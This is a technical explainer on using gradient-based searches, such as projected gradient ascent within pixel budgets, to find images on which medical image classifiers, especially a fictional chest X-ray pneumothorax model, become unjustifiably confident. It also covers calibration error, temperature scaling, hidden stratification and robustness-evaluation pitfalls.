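# Gradient-based probes for overconfident regions of medical imaging classifiers

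## Confidence, calibration and gradients in medical image classifiers

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a probability for each diagnosis it covers. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through many steps of simple arithmetic, using constants called weights that are learned from labelled images. Sometimes the probability is high and the diagnosis is wrong. A gradient probe searches for such cases before the classifier is used on patients. It uses the classifier's derivatives to change an image step by step, looking for images on which the probability rises or stays high even though the image gives no more reason for the diagnosis than before. Researchers developed much of the method on everyday photographs, and there is little direct evidence from medical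 images, so it matters which kind of image a result came from.

A gradient probe involves no training, but in machine learning "probe" often means a linear probe, a small model trained on a network's internal activations. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 linear probes to a chest X-ray model to follow how its confidence builds up from layer to layer.

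### From pixels to probabilities

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a typical network, a DenseNet-121, on 14 chest findings. The network takes each X-ray as a 320 × 320 grid of pixel values and condenses it to a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 features in each cell. It then averages each feature over the grid and forms 14 weighted sums of the averages. These sums are the logits, one per finding. A logit can be any real number, and a larger one means a higher predicted probability of that finding.

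There are two common ways to turn logits into probabilities. Where the diagnoses exclude one another, the classifier uses the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of diagnosis k and K is the number of diagnoses. A breast ultrasound classifier that must choose between normal, benign and malignant assigns them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when their logits are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities always add up to one, so raising one lowers the others.

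A patient can have pneumonia and fluid around the lung at once, so a classifier for chest X-rays passes each logit z through its own sigmoid, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and the probabilities need not sum to 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a logit of 3 gives 0.95.

Later calculations use a fictional classifier with a single sigmoid output, the probability of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall). The classifier labels a film positive when this probability is above 0.5. For one film on which radiologists find no pneumothorax, it returns 0.70, or a logit of 0.85.

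Confidence is the probability that a classifier assigns to the label it predicts. For the fictional film, that is 0.70. A film with a pneumothorax probability of 0.10 gets the label "no pneumothorax", with a confidence of 0.90. Chapagai and colleagues, however, tuned a separate threshold for each finding, so a positive result in their system need not mean a probability above one half. The commercial product in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* gives each finding a score from 1 to 100 and marks it positive above 50. The investigators had no access to scores of 50 and below, so they could not assess calibration. A gradient probe needs more than scores, because computing derivatives normally requires the network itself, including its weights.

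### When confidence matches accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of its predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right, and the same should hold at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

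No finite test set has enough predictions at each exact value of p, so in practice one sorts them into bins of similar confidence and compares averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the weighted mean of the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the number in the whole test set. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 88 of them are right. The gap is 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07. If the test set holds 1,000 predictions, this bin adds only (100/1,000) × 0.07 = 0.007 to the ECE.

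A bin of predictions is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, because it uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found an ECE of roughly 4 to 10% for most of the networks they tested, mainly on everyday photographs. They attribute this error to the training loss. After a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident in those answers.

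Those figures are dated, and they don't transfer neatly to medical images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that lessons from photographs applied only partly to four medical datasets. Correction methods worked about as well on skin images as on photographs, but the more elaborate ones may not generalise to medical images overall. On real chest X-rays, Pedersen and colleagues found overconfidence despite respectable discrimination. Their pneumothorax model reached an AUROC of 0.839 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). AUROC, also written AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease scores higher than one without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing.

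A classifier can be well calibrated and still fail to detect disease. In the Spanish collection that Pedersen and colleagues also used, 0.4% of films show a pneumothorax. A program that returned a probability of 0.004 for every film would be almost perfectly calibrated but would miss every case.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax or sigmoid. Guo and colleagues give the corrected confidence as

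q = max_k softmax(z / T)_k

A T above 1 moves the probabilities towards the middle, and T = 1 leaves them unchanged. Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a set of labelled validation images, without changing the classifier's weights. The predicted diagnosis stays the same, because dividing all logits by the same positive number does not change which is largest. In the bin above, for a classifier with one sigmoid output, a temperature of about 1.48 would lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.88. A temperature fitted at one hospital may not suit another.

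Temperature scaling cannot distinguish a confident error from a confident correct answer. In a classifier with a single output, two films with the same logit have the same confidence as each other both before and after scaling. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with two simulated models that give identical answers. The first model's confidence equals its true chance of being right, while the second model's confidence is the same chance compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1. Their ECEs are 0.02 and 0.45 respectively. Yet confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both models, with an AUC of 0.82, because the order of the predictions is the same.

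Calibration can worsen on real images even as errors become rarer among the most confident predictions, so a low ECE is weak evidence that a classifier makes few confident errors. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) averaged the outputs of two networks on 917 images of single cervical cells. ECE rose from 0.0247 to 0.0339, but the share of images that could be accepted before the first error, starting from the most confident prediction, also rose, from 18.3% to 72.8%. The averaged model was not better in every respect, since it missed 14 abnormal cells and the better single network missed 10.

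Labels are a further problem because experts often disagree about an image and a dataset usually keeps only the majority vote. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial dataset in which one cluster of points had divided labels. Temperature scaling cut the ECE against the majority vote from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against the actual spread of labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

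### What depends on the number

In a clinic, a classifier's confidence can determine whether anybody looks at an image. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a physician reviews images with low-confidence predictions and a confident mistake that skips this review can be disastrous. Confidence may matter even when a physician does review the image. Tao and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that a radiologist who sees 90% confidence in a diagnosis may follow it up less closely.

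This has gone furthest with chest X-rays. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that sets normal films aside without a radiologist. The share set aside ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, with a weighted average of 42.3%. In a study of visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, the software set aside about 936,000 films, of which 749 were abnormal. Such errors are hard to find by sampling because they make up fewer than one in a thousand of the films set aside. The reviewers conclude that these systems are ready for clinical use, though one of the two best results they report comes from their own study.

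Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, report that one product already has European approval for this use, while British law still requires a human to sign the report. They also note that hospitals find reporting mistakes partly through discrepancy audits of radiologists' reports, a check that is lost if no radiologist reports the normal films. They propose that radiologists report a random selection of the films set aside.

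In this kind of triage, the dangerous error is a confident "normal" prediction for an abnormal film. The fictional pneumothorax film is a false alarm, but the arithmetic is the same with the sign of the logit reversed.

### How a good test result can hide confident errors

The standard safeguard is a held-out test set of labelled images that were not used in training. It is indispensable, but it measures average performance over those images. In a perfectly calibrated bin at confidence 0.95, five in every hundred predictions are still wrong. The ECE is the same whether those errors are spread randomly across patients or all come from one type of patient.

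*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows that a classifier's overall AUC can hide much worse performance on a clinically important subgroup. A network trained on the NIH chest films had an overall AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist then marked which of the pneumothorax films showed a chest drain, and the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain but 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so they dominated the average. Because a drain is the treatment, patients without one may have a collapsed lung that nobody has found yet, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

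The drain is a shortcut, meaning a feature that accompanies the diagnosis in the training data but is not evidence of it. Shortcuts can produce the kind of confidence that a gradient probe is meant to detect. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that predicted pneumothorax probabilities were consistently higher on films with a drain, even among patients without pneumothorax. Among the pneumothorax-free films in their Stanford data that were labelled for the presence or absence of a drain, 23.0% of the men's and 14.7% of the women's showed one.

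The strength of the effect depends on the model. Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap on the NIH films, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. However, another network produced their drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and three of the five such images they inspected were labelled "no drain" but contained one. The true gap could well differ from the one they measured.

A test set can also contain none of the images that a classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier fails confidently on a kind of film that turns up once in 10,000. A test set of 3,000 films has a 74% chance of containing none of these, but a hospital that takes 100,000 films a year would take about ten of them. Collecting more test films helps slowly, and the alternative is to search for the failures directly.

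### Following the gradient uphill

The gradient of a logit with respect to the image can give a search its direction. It is a list of derivatives, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel gets brighter. For a linear classifier with logit z = w·x + b, where x is the image written as a list of pixel values, the gradient is w for every image. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates the network as linear near a given image, with the gradient at that image in the role of w. A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives.

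To follow the gradient uphill, one adds a small multiple of it to the image, recomputes it at the new image, and repeats:

x_new = x + η × ∇z(x)

Here ∇z(x) is the gradient at image x, and η is the step size, which must be small because the linear approximation holds only near x. Raising the fictional film's confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 requires increasing its logit by 1.35, from 0.85 to 2.20. A single pixel is unlikely to do that, but a 320 × 320 film has 102,400 pixels, and small contributions in the same direction add up.

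Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit rather than the softmax probability, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the logits of the other diagnoses. With a single sigmoid output, the two gradients point in the same direction, but the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times that of the logit. This factor is 0.21 at a probability of 0.70 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so a search on the probability becomes very slow in the high-confidence regions of interest.

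Training also uses gradients, but it adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss over a whole collection of labelled images, which stay fixed. A probe adjusts the image instead and keeps the weights fixed, so the classifier doesn't change.

A saliency map shows how sensitive the classifier's output is to each pixel. One computes the gradient once, at the unaltered image, and displays the size of each derivative as a heatmap. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a popular variant that uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarser map of the regions that contribute to a diagnosis. Both maps describe the classifier's response to the original image, but do not show how far confidence would rise if the image changed.

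A classifier can produce a sensible-looking heatmap for a wrong prediction. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per model, at the hospital that supplied the training films and at two external sites. Between 47% and 66% of the positive predictions were wrong, and their heatmaps were usually as anatomically plausible as those of the correct ones. The models' confidence was a better but still modest indicator of error, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69 for telling right predictions from wrong ones. Adding a measure of how far the heatmap concentrated on the chest improved error detection by at most 0.011.

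## Deciding what the probe may change and what counts as unjustified confidence

Two teams can probe the same classifier and reach opposite conclusions because they set different rules beforehand. One team may count only wrong diagnoses, while the other counts any rise in confidence that a radiologist cannot explain. They may also set different limits on how much each pixel can change, such as one grey level or eight.

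### Three standards of justification

Under the label standard, confidence is unjustified if the prediction is wrong. This standard is easy to apply because a test set already has a label for every film.

The evidence standard compares the starting image, which is the real image where the search begins, with the altered version. If the classifier's confidence has increased but a qualified reader, such as a radiologist, judges that both images contain the same diagnostic evidence, the increase is an unsupported rise. This is the only standard that needs a reader during the check.

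Under the similarity standard, confidence is unjustified if the training set contains no similar cases. One measure of similarity is kernel density, which Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used to detect altered images:

KD(x) = mean of exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / σ²) over training images x′ of the predicted class

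Here h(x) is the list of features that the network computes from image x, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. On retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images, detectors based on this measure separated altered images from real ones with an AUC above 0.99. Because the measure compares the network's features, two X-rays that are close by this measure may look quite different to a radiologist.

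The standards often conflict. Suppose a film shows a real pneumothorax, and an invisible change raises the classifier's confidence from 0.70 to 0.95. The prediction is right, but the increase is unsupported. A film with a chest drain and no pneumothorax may get a confident positive result because the training set contains many similar films of drained pneumothoraces, but the prediction is still wrong. In a third case, the classifier correctly detects a large, obvious pneumothorax in a patient whose heart lies on the right side of the chest, but the training set may contain no similar film.

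A developer might object that the classifier has found real evidence that radiologists cannot see. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, show that this can happen. They altered each training image by at most 4/255 of the brightness range so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged but mislabelled. A second network trained only on these images still reached 81.6% balanced accuracy on real chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. On tissue slides it reached 59.2%, against 11% for guessing. Most such networks fell to barely above chance when the test images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded, which is a good reason not to rely on invisible patterns. The exception was the pneumonia network, which held up well. All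 the images were only 32 × 32 pixels.

Even if the probe makes only small changes, a reader may still have to check the altered images, though skipping that check would save money. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) takes roughly the opposite view, arguing that small, bounded noise cannot alter an image in unpredictable ways. But small differences matter more in radiology than in photography. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, measured how closely two images can resemble each other while carrying different labels. By their measure, "label sharpness", radiology datasets typically scored about 2.5 times as high as photograph datasets. The edge of a small pneumothorax is a faint line, and the probe's search could conceivably draw part of one.

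### The quantity to raise

A search usually does better with the logit than with the probability, which slows it down at high confidence. In a softmax classifier, however, raising one logit may not raise the probability, because the other logits can rise too. The margin takes account of them:

m = z_k − (largest logit among the other diagnoses)

With K diagnoses, a margin of m guarantees a probability of at least 1 / (1 + (K − 1)exp(−m)). For the breast ultrasound classifier with three diagnoses, a margin of 2.89 guarantees at least 0.90. With a single sigmoid output, the margin is the logit.

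A required margin has to fit the classifier's range of outputs. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) searched for errors in a network that rates how visible small cylinders are in CT scans of a plastic test object. The search's success rate hardly changed until the required margin reached about 0.5, then dropped sharply because the search could not separate the outputs any further.

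The team should also say whether its confidence threshold applies before or after temperature scaling. With a temperature of 1.48, a raw confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.82.

### Choosing the starting images

Correctly classified images are plentiful but can give a misleading result. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, raised a network's confidence on everyday photographs while keeping its predicted labels fixed. On one dataset, where the network was 96.6% accurate, the search raised its average confidence from 0.936 to 0.992, and the ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.028. Because nearly all the predictions were right, pushing confidence towards 1 made the network look better calibrated.

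A probe can find dangerous errors more directly by starting from wrong predictions. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), again working with photographs, made networks more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones with tiny changes to the images that left accuracy unchanged. However, a good classifier makes few mistakes to start from.

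Raising confidence takes less effort on borderline images. For one network, Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 9.8 queries to raise confidence from about 80% to 91%, but 36.5 to raise it from about 90% to 99%. For another network, the averages were 56 and 884. A sigmoid output shows the same pattern, since the logit must increase by 0.81 to raise confidence from 0.80 to 0.90, but by 2.40 to raise it from 0.90 to 0.99. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the starting confidences.

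A random sample will contain few examples of rare findings. In the Spanish chest X-ray collection, 1,000 random films would include about four with a pneumothorax, and most of those might have drains, so a team should sample separately by finding and by patient group. Averages can hide large differences even between common diagnoses. In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, a study of brain MRI, changes of the same size flipped 83% of meningioma predictions but 34% of glioma predictions. Random noise of that size flipped none, so random noise is a useful control.

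### Gradients or queries

Without the network's weights, a team can only submit images and read the scores. Estimating a gradient by changing one pixel at a time would take more than 100,000 queries for one step on a 320 × 320 film, but other query methods need far fewer. Obadinma and colleagues raised confidence with an average of 16 queries per image on one network and 525 on another. Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, had already changed diagnoses in three clinical domains, both with and without full access.

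A hospital can use queries to probe a product whose weights it cannot see. Full access is still better, because a search that finds nothing is stronger evidence if it used exact gradients than if it used only queries. Some products also hide low scores, so on most negative films a query search cannot tell whether a small change to the image raised the score.

### Perturbation budgets in clinical units

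A perturbation budget is the largest change to the starting image that the search may make, together with the measure of size. The two usual measures of a list of pixel changes δ are:

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δ_i|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²)

An L∞ budget keeps each pixel's change small but lets every pixel change. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a common choice is 8/255, or eight grey levels in an 8-bit image. Changing every pixel of a 320 × 320 film by that amount gives an L2 size of about 10. An L2 budget of 10 would also allow the search to turn a 10 × 10 patch from black to white, which anyone would notice. L2 is useful for finding sensitivity to small, concentrated features, but its results take the reader more work to assess.

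The effect of a given budget also depends on the number of pixels. Raising the fictional film's logit by 1.35 within an L∞ budget of 1/255 takes an average derivative of about 0.0034 per pixel, if the derivatives stay constant. On a 32 × 32 image, the average derivative would have to be 100 times as large, so a budget that looks safe on thumbnails may not be safe at full size.

For CT, a budget converts into Hounsfield units (HU), a density scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. A CT display shows only a chosen range of this scale, called a window. The conversions below use the typical window widths in Radiopaedia's *windowing ct* and apply when the classifier receives the windowed image.

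| L∞ budget | Abdominal soft-tissue window (400 HU) | Lung window (1,500 HU) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.6 HU | 5.9 HU |
| 4/255 | 6.3 HU | 23.5 HU |
| 8/255 | 12.5 HU | 47 HU |

*Evaluation of Radiation Dose and Image Quality in Clinical Routine Protocols* cites noise of 3.5 to 5.7 HU across scanners and protocols, and an American College of Radiology tolerance of ±7 HU at the centre of a test object. Compared with either figure, 8/255 is a large change even in the soft-tissue window. But differences between scanners can be larger. *Harmonized low‐dose computed tomographic protocols for quantitative lung imaging using dose modulation* reports an average difference of 18 HU on standard test foams and a maximum of 62 HU, although a pig-lung sample differed by less than 3 HU.

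The window also determines what a reader can see. In a teaching example from the University of Vermont, a large pneumothorax is invisible in the soft-tissue window and obvious in the lung window. Readers should judge altered scans in the window they would use for the diagnosis.

A change can be small enough and still be one no scanner would produce. A calibration difference shifts neighbouring pixels together, whereas an L∞ search can push each pixel up or down independently. Real CT noise also has a texture, which in *Quantitation of clinical feedback on image quality differences* was strongest at about 3 cycles per centimetre. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel across a 35 cm, 512-pixel scan has about 7. Checking overall brightness will not reveal such changes. Balli and colleagues found that successful searches left most image statistics almost unchanged but shifted one measure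 of texture by 20 to 35%.

Software can introduce other impossible changes. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) copied grey X-rays into three colour channels to suit its networks. Unless the search keeps these channels equal, it can add colour to an X-ray. A search may also change pixels by fractions of a grey level, and these changes can disappear when the image is saved in 8 bits.

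Plain X-rays have no Hounsfield scale, so their budgets have to be defined in grey levels after a stated preprocessing. On inputs rescaled from −1 to 1, a change of 8/255 is only four grey levels. In the brain MRI study, a change of 0.03 meant 3% of a standard deviation.

### How much the choices matter on chest X-rays

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) reviewed 16 earlier papers and ran their own tests on three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases. All 16 papers based their conclusions on a single chest X-ray dataset, and nine used only one network design. Nine reduced the task to two classes, although a patient can have several diseases at once. Most used potentially strong searches but gave them few steps and small budgets. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues also criticise treating the label as certain when radiologists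 disagree, and treating all errors as equally harmful. They recommend a realistic account of what the searcher can access, explicit assumptions about the training data, a measure suited to the task, and strong searches aimed at the most harmful errors.

In their own tests, the results varied widely with each choice. With a budget of 1/255, a model trained on NIH films kept 13.8% accuracy for the top label on NIH films, 34.4% on films from Stanford's CheXpert collection and 3.3% on the Spanish films. It was the most robust model on NIH films by that measure, but a model trained on the Spanish films did better when the top three labels counted. Of two network designs, one was more robust on NIH films and the other on Spanish films. In a further test, the model that ranked best by mean squared error got none of its top labels right.

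These figures are less reliable than they look. The tables omit accuracy on unaltered films, so it is unclear how much the search reduced it. Top-label accuracy also rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget grew. A thorough search would not produce this rise, because every change permitted under a small budget is also permitted under a larger one. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few. Their results are good evidence that the choices matter, but they do little to show that any of these models is robust.

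Ma and colleagues compared two different kinds of search when they claimed that medical images need smaller changes than photographs. Their own searches accepted any wrong label, and budgets below 1/255 were enough to push accuracy under 1% on retinal images, chest X-rays and skin images. The figure for photographs, more than 8/255, came from another group's searches for one particular wrong label. Their pneumothorax classifier for chest X-rays was also weak on unaltered images, with an AUC of only 0.61 despite 94% accuracy.

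Konz and Mazurowski made a fairer comparison by training the same six network designs on seven radiology and four photograph datasets, each with two classes and the same number of training images, and applying the same one-step search to every classifier. The radiology classifiers were typically easier to disturb. Later support for the claim is weaker than it seems. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, repeats it with figures for CT, mammography and MRI but none for photographs. The claim is probably right for radiology, though the size of the gap is unknown. A team that copies its budget from work on photographs may miss how little change its classifier can tolerate.

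### A specification for the pneumothorax classifier

The specification below is for the fictional classifier. The probe searches only towards the wrong diagnosis, because extra confidence in a correct diagnosis harms fewer patients. The team writes down the specification and the pass mark before running anything.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Archive the exact weights and preprocessing code; use confidence before temperature scaling |
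| Quantity | Raise the pneumothorax logit on films without pneumothorax; lower it on films with one |
| What counts | The wrong label reaches 0.90 or more (a false-confidence event), and at least two of three radiologists see no added evidence for it (an unsupported rise) |
| Starting images | 400 films from 400 patients: 100 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, half men and half women; the wrong label starts below 0.90 |
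| Selection | A radiologist confirms the pneumothorax and drain labels; draw at random and keep the list of films and starting probabilities |
| Access | Full gradients; record the search method, steps, step size and restarts |
| Permitted changes | One grey channel at 320 × 320, whole grey levels only, values from 0 to 255 |
| Budgets | L∞ of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255; report the L2 size as well |
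| Control | Random changes of the same size on the same films |
| Reading | Show each pair in random order at clinical display settings; mix in identical pairs and pairs where one film has a real, small pneumothorax |
| Also record | Kernel density of each altered film, compared with held-out real films |

A second run could restrict changes to pixels outside both the lungs and the space around them, where no evidence of pneumothorax can appear. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead confined changes to the lesion area in skin and retinal images.

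The fictional film is from the group with neither pneumothorax nor drain, and its score starts at 0.70. Suppose the search raises the score to 0.93 within a budget of 2/255, but rounding to whole grey levels lowers it to 0.88. The film then does not count at 2/255, so the team tries again at 4/255.

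## Raising confidence with small changes to real images

The fictional pneumothorax film has the wrong label from the start. The most direct probe keeps that label and searches for small changes to the film that make the classifier more confident in that label. The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call projected gradient descent (PGD) even when the search maximizes its objective.

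### The search, step by step

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the update as

x_next = P(x + η × ∇f(x))

Here f is the quantity to raise, η is the step size, and P is the projection, which replaces an image outside the perturbation budget with the nearest one inside it. Under an L∞ budget, the search normally uses only the sign of each derivative, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by the same amount η. A full search from one real image x₀ runs as follows:

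1. Start at x₀, or at a random image within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of f and move every pixel by η in the direction that raises f.
3. Project: pull back any pixel that is now more than ε (the L∞ budget) from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Classify the new image. If the label is unchanged and f is higher than ever before, save the image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of steps, then restart from another random image.
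6. Round the best image to whole grey levels, and check its label and confidence again.

Restarts matter because a deep network's confidence can have many separate peaks within the budget, and a single climb ends at one of them.

Researchers enforce the label check in different ways. Obadinma and colleagues discard any update that changes the label or fails to improve the objective. A gradient search can get stuck under that rule, because the updates that change confidence most would often flip the label. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, let the search pass through images that break the rule and return the best one that obeys it. This seems better for a probe because it restricts the search less.

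The pneumothorax film will pass the check, because a positive label flips only when the logit falls below 0 and the search pushes the logit up. With a softmax, a label can stop being the top prediction even as its probability rises, but only while that probability is below 0.5. For films that the classifier gets right, the search must first move the probability across 0.5, and only images beyond that point count. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, most of the 400 films in the specification will fall into this group.

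Obadinma and colleagues stopped searching for higher confidence once it passed 0.99, or after 1,000 iterations. Using all the steps and recording the highest confidence is safer. A team interested only in false-confidence events could save computing time by stopping at 0.90, but rounding can lower a film's confidence back below that threshold, and the search would not show whether the film could have reached 0.95.

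### What a linear model predicts

Suppose the pneumothorax classifier were linear, with logit z = w·x + b. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the best change adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. The logit then rises by

ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … ) = ε‖w‖₁

Suppose the L1 norm ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, is 300, which averages about 0.003 for each of the film's 102,400 pixels, and ε is 0.01. The logit can then rise by ε‖w‖₁ = 3, from 0.847 to 3.847, which raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.979. With a step size of 0.0025, the search reaches this probability in four steps.

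| Step | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.847 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 1.597 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2.347 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 3.097 | 0.957 |
| 4 | 3.847 | 0.979 |

The film becomes a false-confidence event at the second step. A fifth step would change nothing, because the projection would undo it.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If all the weights are equally large and each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.009. The search moves the logit about 320 times as far (the square root of the number of pixels) because it gives every contribution the same sign.

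An 8-bit film cannot change by exactly 0.01, which is 2.55 grey levels. A change of two whole levels would give a logit of 3.20 and a probability of 0.961. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the true maximum may be higher or lower than this estimate. The linear model is still a useful check on a search. If the L1 norm of the gradient at the starting film implies a logit rise of 3 and the search achieves 0.2, the gap should be investigated.

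### Why the search should climb the logit

The gradient of the probability contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks as confidence rises. Suppose a search ignores the budget and takes plain gradient steps, without the sign, and its first step adds 0.75 to the logit. On the linear model's logit, the search gets from 0.70 to 0.99 in five steps and reaches 0.999 in another four. On the probability, it takes nearly 30 steps to reach 0.99 and about 250 more to reach 0.999, so anyone watching would conclude that confidence had levelled off.

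Sign steps ignore the size of each derivative, so they avoid this slowdown until the factor rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid output rounds to exactly 1 at a logit of about 17. In 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often use for speed, this happens at about 8. Every derivative of the probability is then zero, and the search cannot move. This can happen when a classifier detects an obvious pneumothorax with near certainty. A search that tries to lower the probability would then leave the film unchanged, and it would look as if no small change could make the classifier miss the pneumothorax.

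Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and a common objective for searches, has the same weakness. For an image with correct label y, Croce and Hein write its gradient as

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the other labels i

As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0. This effect has been demonstrated on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Nearly all the derivatives were exactly zero, and a 100-step search was ineffective. Dividing the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which changes no predicted label, made the same search much more successful.

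Using the logit, or the margin in a classifier with several diagnoses, avoids most of this problem. Croce and Hein ran searches on 43 networks, nearly all built to resist such changes. With the best fixed step size, an average of 54.8% of images stayed correctly classified when the searches used cross-entropy, and 50.4% when they used the margin. An automatic step size lowered the averages by only about one more percentage point, so the objective mattered more than the step size in these tests.

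### When a search finds nothing

A search can fail even when a suitable image exists within the budget. One cause is masked gradients, which are zero or misleading even though small changes to the image would change the confidence. Ordinary training can produce them, although researchers mostly associate them with networks altered to resist attack. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned ballots. Standard gradient searches failed on the three convolutional networks because rounding had turned the derivatives into zeros. A loss based on the difference between the logits solved the problem. A pneumothorax classifier is similar to these networks because it also makes a yes-or-no decision, often on grey images and often with extreme confidence.

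Mahmood and colleagues noticed that some images kept their correct label even when the search could change them without limit. This had to be a failure of the search rather than a real property of the classifier, because an unlimited search could replace an empty bubble with a filled one. The same test takes little compute for a chest X-ray classifier. With no limit, the search should be able to push every film to high confidence in either label. If it can't, its results at a limit of 2/255 mean little.

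Croce and Hein found that progress with a fixed step size levels off after a few steps, so running the search for longer may not help, and a large step count is weak evidence that the search was thorough. Their version starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far.

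The best safeguard is to run a second search that uses no gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that changes randomly placed square patches of the image by as much as the budget allows, keeping each change that improves the score. Masked gradients cannot affect it, and on standard benchmarks it sometimes outperformed searches with full access to the model. If it raises confidence further than the gradient search on the same films, the gradient search has failed.

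Croce and Hein combined this method, at 5,000 queries per image, with three gradient searches. They tested the combination on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that proposed defenses against such attacks. For nearly all the classifiers, it found more errors than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it lowered accuracy to more than ten percentage points below the reported figure. Running 5,000 queries on each of the 400 films in the pneumothorax specification would take two million classifications per budget. That is feasible with archived weights, but perhaps not through a vendor's interface.

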